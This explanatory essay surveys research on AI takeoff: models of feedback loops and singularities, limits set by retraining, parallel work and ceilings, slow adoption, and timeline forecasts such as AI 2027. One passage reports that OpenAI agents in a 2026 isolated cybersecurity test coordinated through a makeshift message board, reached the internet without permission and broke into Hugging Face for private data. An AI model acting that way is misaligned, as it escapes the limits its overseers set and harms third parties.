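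In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion fades after roughly a thousandfold improvement, and hardware then drives a slower acceleration. In another, software and chip design together are too weak to cause an explosion. Progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up only as robots expand chip production, but capabilities eventually double within months or less.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can do so together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better software helps hardware research, better hardware helps software research, and higher output pays for more of both. In a simplified version by Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength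 of 0.7 would fade by itself. If AI's earnings also bought enough chips to add 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

This can require surprisingly little automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the research, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. Automating a task in hardware research contributes several times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced infinite growth within six years.

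But the 13% and six-year figures both depend on the assumption that σ between tasks is 1, which rules out the kind of bottleneck in dispute. With a lower σ, extra AI labour would become less and less useful, and AI would have to keep taking over new tasks quickly to compensate. Growth could also accelerate slowly. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach explosive growth.

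## Fourth premise: rounds of improvement get shorter and room for improvement remains

AI research takes time even when there are enough chips. A company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. The generation time is how long one round of this takes, from start to usable successor.

The growth model behind r leaves this delay out. It treats software as improving continuously, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. If r stays above 1, growth in the model is singular, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. The model can still be useful if it describes growth well for a while before it breaks down, but Ord shows that its behaviour changes a great deal once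 improvement comes in rounds.

### When growth reaches infinity

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published the example that Yudkowsky used eleven years later. In it, AIs keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling takes two years, so the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. This sum approaches 4, so computing speed reaches infinity at year 4.

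Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four rounds stay the same, but the fifth takes three months instead of six weeks.

| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
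| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum, computers are only 32 times as fast at year 4. From then on their speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth.

Ord's theorem covers every case of this kind. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ the amount that it adds to capability, A. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition:** ΣTₙ converges. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, as in the ancient paradoxes of Zeno.
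- **The boundlessness condition:** ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity. The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

If only finitely many rounds finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds finish but their gains add up to a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total. If infinitely many rounds finish and their gains add up to more than any finite total, capability passes every finite level before that date.

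Shorter rounds alone don't guarantee a singularity. If the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains are. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all the rounds together take about 100 years. There is then a singularity even if the gains shrink from 1 to ½ to ⅓ and so on.

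These two cases also show that singular growth can be much less dramatic than growth that never reaches infinity. In the singular case, with slightly shorter rounds and shrinking gains, a capability that started at 1 would reach only about 70 after half a century. In the other case, Ord pairs longer rounds with enormous gains, so that each round multiplies the capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, it would pass 2,000 in under two years and have more than 600 digits three months later.

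Growth can be super-exponential, meaning that its rate keeps rising, without ever reaching infinity. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after that, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but remain finite on every future date. In the usual growth equation, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date, because the equation has no minimum generation time. Ord argues that when improvement comes in rounds, super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case.

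Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If every round takes three months but successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, capability rises more than 32,000-fold in a year and the doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days. In Solomonoff's example, a three-month minimum generation time leads to steady exponential growth only because each round achieves at most one doubling. A much larger research workforce might achieve more in each round.

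A measure of AI ability can also become infinite without the AI doing anything impossible. For example, if an AI's reliability rises to 100%, the average time between its failures becomes infinite. Ord considers METR's time horizon a somewhat similar measure. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like METR's perfectly at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples.

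### How short the rounds could get

Different ways of improving AI have very different generation times. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and changing a model's "scaffold", the software that gives it instructions and tools, takes seconds.

Ord thinks AI could shorten many of these loops substantially but is very unlikely to bring the duration of any of them close to zero. The fastest loops also change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably run out of improvements soon unless its underlying model also improved.

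A training run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues mention two ways to avoid that delay. More efficient methods could reach the same ability with less training, and a company could keep improving one model through post-training (further training after pretraining). They found no direct evidence on the limits of either approach. Ord's objection to the scaffold loop applies less strongly to post-training, which changes the model itself.

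Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much training runs would slow an acceleration. Davidson assumes that after full automation, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half as much computation. Needing six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration take about 20% longer.

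That estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. Davidson also simulated a more sudden change, in which AI takes over the research while training runs are still long and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. This table gives the time until software becomes infinitely good in the simulation:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
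|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins or companies can make large gains without retraining.

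In all these simulations, capability still goes to infinity because they let training become faster without limit. Davidson says capability would run into some other limit first. Even a moderate reduction in training time uses up a lot of progress, since going from 100 days to one day takes between six and seven doublings of efficiency. Shortening training also requires spreading the calculation over many chips at once. Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies can't do that well enough.

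### How much research can happen at once

Other work besides training also has to happen in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. With today's tools, no number of additional engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

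Standard growth models allow for some of this through λ, which measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. A million times as many make it a thousand times as fast, and the model puts no maximum on the speedup. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible and adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at any one time. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up research and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

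After full automation, the outcome depends on how quickly these tools improve:

- **As fast as the research workforce grows:** The limit doesn't matter, and the usual condition for an explosion applies.
- **More slowly than the workforce, but faster than the AI software itself:** An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- **Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth:** Automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate for ever.

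An r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion on fixed chips, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

Trammell expects two main bottlenecks in AI research. One is that parts of every experiment have to wait for earlier calculations, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one faster. The other is coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers a project can use, after which coordination would become a bottleneck again.

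Nobody knows how low the limit is. Trammell says researchers have barely studied it. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to make a small language model's training more efficient. The experiment would show when extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His argument mainly weakens forecasts of when it would happen and how long it would last, because those forecasts usually assume companies can make good use of any number of AI researchers.

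### How much room is left

Even if the rounds are short, progress has to slow down when there is little left to improve. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, but that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does. Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself:** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
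- **Resources:** An AI that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but expanding that far would take a very long time.
- **The type of hardware:** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm:** The best possible neural network may use its computing power much less well than some other kind of program.
- **Training data:** The available data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people never put into words.
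- **Flaws in the first AI:** Progress may stall before any of these limits because of weaknesses in the system that started it.

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well before the first of these limits, though discussions often assume it would continue until it got there. He adds that different explosions could stop at different levels. A software explosion on fixed chips is especially likely to stop early, because its hardware would still limit it.

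Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to quantify the remaining room for improvement. It starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to automate AI research took 10^28 calculations to train, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. Davidson and Houlden widen this to between 100-fold and a million-fold, then list ways AI might learn more efficiently than people.

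| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience than fits into a human life | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
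| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

The low estimates multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden thought the high total was extreme and suspected it counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10 billion. Adding the gap between the first such AI and the human brain brings the total to 6 to 16 tenfold improvements. Effective compute for training had been growing about tenfold a year, so they treated this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

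This would far exceed any gain on record. The largest comparable gain Davidson and Houlden cite is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The returns to research effort, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, progress stops accelerating after a sixth of the software doublings needed to reach that limit.

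The amount of computing power stays fixed, although it drove half of recent progress in their model. Software therefore has to advance six years to produce three years' worth of overall AI progress. They give these probabilities:

| Overall progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

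For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Allowing for retraining changed the one-year results by no more than two percentage points. Starting the simulation earlier, with AI speeding up research gradually, raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to about 32%, but this version also used more favourable values for r and the distance to the limit.

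The one-year results depend heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. Software must improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one, and twenty times as fast to fit in ten years. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up already gives about a 60% chance that it is above 6 and a 17% chance that it is above 20. Over a full year, then, later accelerations and slowdowns roughly cancel out across the simulations. Acceleration matters more over four months, when the initial speed-up alone would give only about a 21% chance of three years' progress, roughly half the simulated figure.

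The range for the initial speed-up comes partly from five researchers' guesses and partly from a model in which σ between labour and computing power is 1. If σ were 0.67, and labour and computing power mattered equally, software progress on fixed chips could be at most four times as fast. The company then couldn't make three years of progress in one year, however many AI researchers it had.

In an online discussion of the forecast, a critic objected that the calculation looks much more rigorous than its evidence justifies. For example, the critic saw no reason for fundamentally better learning algorithms to be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Readers who saw only the final percentages would probably think they rested on much more evidence than they do.

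Davidson agreed that the estimates of the limits are especially speculative and that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumes. But he replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that writing down the numbers lets people who disagree with an input see how changing it affects the conclusion. He also argued that the paper contains some evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten years of progress would need about ten tenfold gains in efficiency, more than many technologies have achieved, and r could easily fall below 1 along the way.

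The critic is right that the percentages, including the 60%, are mostly judgement rather than measurement. But this doesn't make a slow takeoff more likely, because a wider range for the limits would include explosions that go much further than Davidson and Houlden expect, as well as ones that end sooner.

### A temporary explosion

Ord describes what an explosion might look like if both generation time and capability have limits. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then becomes super-exponential as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. This assumes that each round improves capability by the same proportion.

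The acceleration in this scenario is temporary, but the fast growth that follows could be more disruptive than the acceleration itself. In Solomonoff's example, a three-month minimum generation time prevents computing speed from becoming infinite at year 4. Speed still rises 256-fold between years 4 and 6, after acceleration has ended, compared with a doubling in the first two years.

Ord also warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration could be dangerous, because people would have a tenth as much time to notice and correct problems. This would be true even if the room for improvement ran out after two or three years.

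## Fifth premise: gains in AI research spread to other abilities and to the economy

A burst of very fast AI research would begin inside a few companies. Its effect on everyone else would depend on what the new models could do besides AI research, and on how quickly people put them to use. Forecasters use "takeoff" for all three kinds of change:

| What speeds up | What it would look like | What it assumes beyond the row above |
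|---|---|---|
| AI research | Software efficiency doubles in weeks instead of a year | – |
| AI ability in general | Models overtake experts in law, biology and management as well as programming | Skills carry over from AI research, or AI learns the others without years of practice in the real world |
| The world | Output, medicine, jobs or weapons change within months or a few years | People and institutions adopt AI quickly, or its effects don't depend on them |

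The growth models that use r, the returns to research effort, describe only the acceleration of AI research. A million AI researchers could be very good at making AI more efficient but unable to run a hospital.

### From AI research to other abilities

Training works best where a computer can check the answer. A model attempts a programming problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Mathematics now allows the same method, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research has a similar advantage, since AI agents can quickly test whether a change helps. Progress in biology may have to rely more on slow, noisy or expensive experiments. More text from the internet won't make up for the lack of quick feedback, because the supply is growing too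 slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028.

Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work. It is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have more data on their own work than on anyone else's. Success in automating AI research would therefore be weak evidence that AI can do jobs without those advantages.

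According to Turing Post, ASI-Bench tests AI models on sixty research projects from eleven sciences, giving them different amounts of help. Scores fell sharply when the models no longer had a written procedure to follow, but taking away further help made little difference. Current models may therefore be good at carrying out a known method but much worse at working out what the method should be.

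METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, could become infinite while this weakness remains. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task falls to 50% at about 6.6 hours, so that is its time horizon. If the risk falls to 1%, the horizon rises to 69 hours. If the AI learns to catch every mistake in time, its success rate no longer falls as tasks get longer, so it never drops to 50% and the horizon is infinite.

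The same AI could fail nine times out of ten at negotiating contracts or deciding which patients need surgery. Its time horizon would still be infinite, because METR's tasks don't include such work.

*When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the AI 2027 scenario, reports a reply from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario and expects a fast takeoff. Lifland argues that AI can't complete large coding projects without fuzzier skills, such as deciding how to approach a project or noticing that it has gone wrong. He expects models that learn these skills from programming to use them in other jobs.

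Second Thoughts doubts that this can replace experience. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, has spent many years testing cars on real roads. Yet when it rented a San Francisco car park next to two apartment buildings, the idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which nobody on the development team seems to have anticipated. In AI 2027, AI research eventually goes 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, which leaves almost no time for discoveries like this one.

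Lifland's argument is more convincing for judgement than for knowledge. An AI with excellent judgement would need fewer trials to learn a new job, but it couldn't deduce facts that nobody had recorded. AI would probably improve at office work that resembles programming sooner than at work that depends on physical experiments or on how people react. Chan and colleagues also think AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

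### From ability to use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They divide technological change into stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models do little to speed up these later stages. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious.

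They restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if it keeps improving rapidly, so they don't think anyone should adopt their view because a model disappoints, or drop it because of a breakthrough. News about what AI can do is therefore a poor test of their view, and evidence about how people use AI is much more relevant.

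Some of that evidence supports them. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Another of their examples is less clear. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available for nearly a year by the summer of 2025. According to O'Reilly, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them each day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which automatically selects when to reason at length, and use of reasoning rose sharply. Much of the delay apparently came from asking users to choose a model, an obstacle OpenAI could remove with a single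 release.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about dismissing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

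In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). It will study the prospects for recursive self-improvement, among other things. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because slow adoption of tools that need supervision is limited evidence about AI that could do a whole job by itself. But the objection doesn't show that adoption would speed up.

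### The slowest essential tasks

Economists have a separate argument for slow change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI company leaders to "weak links", essential tasks that limit total output however abundant everything else becomes. Radiology is a small example. Second Thoughts notes that AI has long outperformed the average radiologist at a range of image-analysis tasks but isn't ready to do the whole job. Thompson reported in May 2026 that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising.

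Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity while the rest of the economy stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of gross domestic product (GDP), and σ measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another, GDP is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for a third.

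| σ | Gain in GDP from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain from automating all cognitive work just under 20%. This figure assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, but with no extra equipment, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%, which is still small for unlimited intellectual labour.

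The gain is small because the set of automated tasks never grows. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If that pattern continues, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

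In a much faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In this model, weak links delay an explosion by decades and prevent it only if some are permanent.

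These scenarios rest on uncertain historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task was at different dates. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation had really happened half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improved would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

A more basic objection is that AI may automate work much faster than any past technology. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 for this reason, though that figure is a personal forecast. Weak links hold back growth only while machines can't do them, so the two sides most need to settle how soon AI and robots can do nearly everything, including physical work.

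GDP could also miss some important changes. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) accepts that growth may respond slowly, but suggests that AI could help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer.

### Effects that do not wait for adoption

Slow adoption elsewhere needn't slow AI research. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use the relevant systems internally first, so they don't have to find a buyer or persuade a hospital to change its procedures.

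Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* replies that AI companies still need customers, both because sales eventually have to justify the enormous cost of training and because customers reveal what a model does badly. This is a serious constraint over several years, especially if progress requires ever more chips, but it matters much less to a software explosion that lasts a few months and uses chips the company already has.

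Technologik also considers an economy in which AI systems mostly trade with one another. For example, someone asks an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease. That AI pays a second AI for a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the copper and silicon, and the third pays a fourth for a power plant. Such an economy could grow very quickly without waiting for consumers to buy anything, but it would still need land, permits, grid connections and evidence that the cure works. Technologik expects very high growth at some point, but doubts that the wider economy will see a super-exponential takeoff this decade.

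Some effects of AI, including harms, don't require the people affected to adopt it. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests that they were supposed to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain private information.

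The weak-links argument gives a reason to expect harm before benefits. Producing much more requires improving nearly every essential task, but breaking one of them can stop the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of someone using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Defences may also depend on adoption more than attacks do. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. They think attack and defence are more likely to keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital, but someone still has to install each fix.

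### Mathematics and business in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

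It was one of several such results. In October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. GeekRadar (December 2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in early December.

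Business changed far less. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 16% of American employees used AI every day.

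The contrast shows that AI can reach the top of a very difficult field while most businesses still don't use it. Anyone who expects the economy to change within months of a major AI advance has to explain why that would happen next time. The contrast also counts against treating the mathematics results as evidence of broad ability, because mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check automatically. AI also didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis entirely by itself. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

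But the business figures can't show that adoption will stay slow. McKinsey published its survey before the mathematics results, and companies need time to make use of a new model. The 37% is the share of companies that report any effect at all, so it could stay flat while the effects grew. Most companies also couldn't use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so there was no reason to expect it to raise their profits.

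The contrast doesn't settle the argument between Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* either. A joint statement from the two sides, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), predicted that AI would probably reach the top of existing tests by 2028 and still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Both sides therefore expected high test scores to come before reliable automation. Early data is similarly inconclusive in Jones and Tonetti's model. When machines improve at their historical rate, futures with explosive growth and futures with permanent weak links look the same for 75 years.

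Mathematics is a partial exception to slow change. A Quanta Magazine journalist found in late 2025 and early 2026 that AI hadn't yet fundamentally changed the subject, but the scale of the change became clearer over the summer. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Mathematics is a small profession and needs no factories, regulators or customers to accept a result, but the survey shows that expectations in such a profession can change within months.

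### Takeoff claims that would survive

If AI improves rapidly only where computers can check its work, AI research could still accelerate, along with programming, mathematics and some kinds of hacking. But superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project defines it, would not necessarily follow soon, because it requires AI to be far ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. How soon it arrived would depend on how quickly AI could learn from experiments and from people.

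If AI's abilities broadened but adoption stayed slow, Bostrom's takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence could still take only months. Claims about rapid economic growth would fail, including Christiano's prediction that the world economy will complete a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. Davidson's measure, which starts when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and ends when it could take over the rest, would be less affected, because it counts tasks that businesses could profitably automate within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do so.

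In the classic fast view that Cotra describes, new technologies arrive within months. For that to happen, laboratories and factories would have to work much faster, in addition to there being superintelligence in a data centre. If they didn't speed up, a country with a six-month lead in AI might gain a large advantage in cyberattacks, but most of its weapons would be little better than its rivals'.

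## How a forecast date is produced and what its critics attack

Most dates for AI milestones come from extending a trend, which involves four choices. The forecaster chooses a milestone, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers, and a measurable trend, such as METR's time horizon. They also choose a curve for extending the trend and a threshold, which is the value the trend will have when the milestone arrives. The forecast date is when the curve crosses the threshold.

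The data settle very little of this. METR can measure how quickly the time horizon has grown, but not how long it must be before a company can do without programmers. In April 2025, two forecasters used the same model, but one put that threshold at 1.5 months of human work and the other at ten years. Critics can attack any of the four choices, or accept them all and object that the date looks more certain than it is.

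### A date from three numbers

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe what they consider the best simple model for dating the Automated Coder. The trend is coding uplift. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference to engineers' speed, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, the gain from using AI, and assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a constant rate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

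- **Uplift today:** 2x
- **Doubling time of (uplift − 1):** 5 months
- **Uplift when the Automated Coder arrives:** 20x

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings:

time = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)) = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028. This table changes one estimate at a time:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Date |
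|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 | Early 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4x | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2x | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| Threshold of 100x | 33 | Spring 2029 |

At this rate of exponential growth, raising the threshold fivefold delays the forecast date by less than a year. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole forecast period in proportion.

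The doubling time depends heavily on two surveys of Anthropic employees, which gave an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x about seven months later. Taken literally, these figures imply that the gain doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. The surveys are also hard to compare because the first figure is the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean.

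A reader of the forecast made a good objection to the threshold. Even a twentyfold speedup of human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them, and the forecast needs evidence that it can. If AI did 95% of coding tasks instantly and couldn't do the rest at all, programmers could work 20 times as fast, but a company that fired them would get nothing finished. The project's full model does estimate when AI could do the whole range of coding tasks, but that estimate depends on an assumption about how much harder the last tasks are than the others.

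The project also forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trends in METR's time horizon and the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people estimated the inputs for all three. They tried to make their estimates before seeing the results, though Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

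The calculation doesn't describe what happens after the threshold, so it would give spring 2028 whether superintelligence followed four months or forty years later.

### The two models behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Its two accompanying timeline models forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder.

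The first model extends METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland set the threshold horizon at ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. They gave roughly 40% probability each to a steady doubling time and to a super-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research during that time.

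The second model, which its creators preferred, starts from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds estimates for several remaining gaps, such as the ability to handle large, complex software projects.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique based on the models' code. The main target was the super-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, then n doublings take

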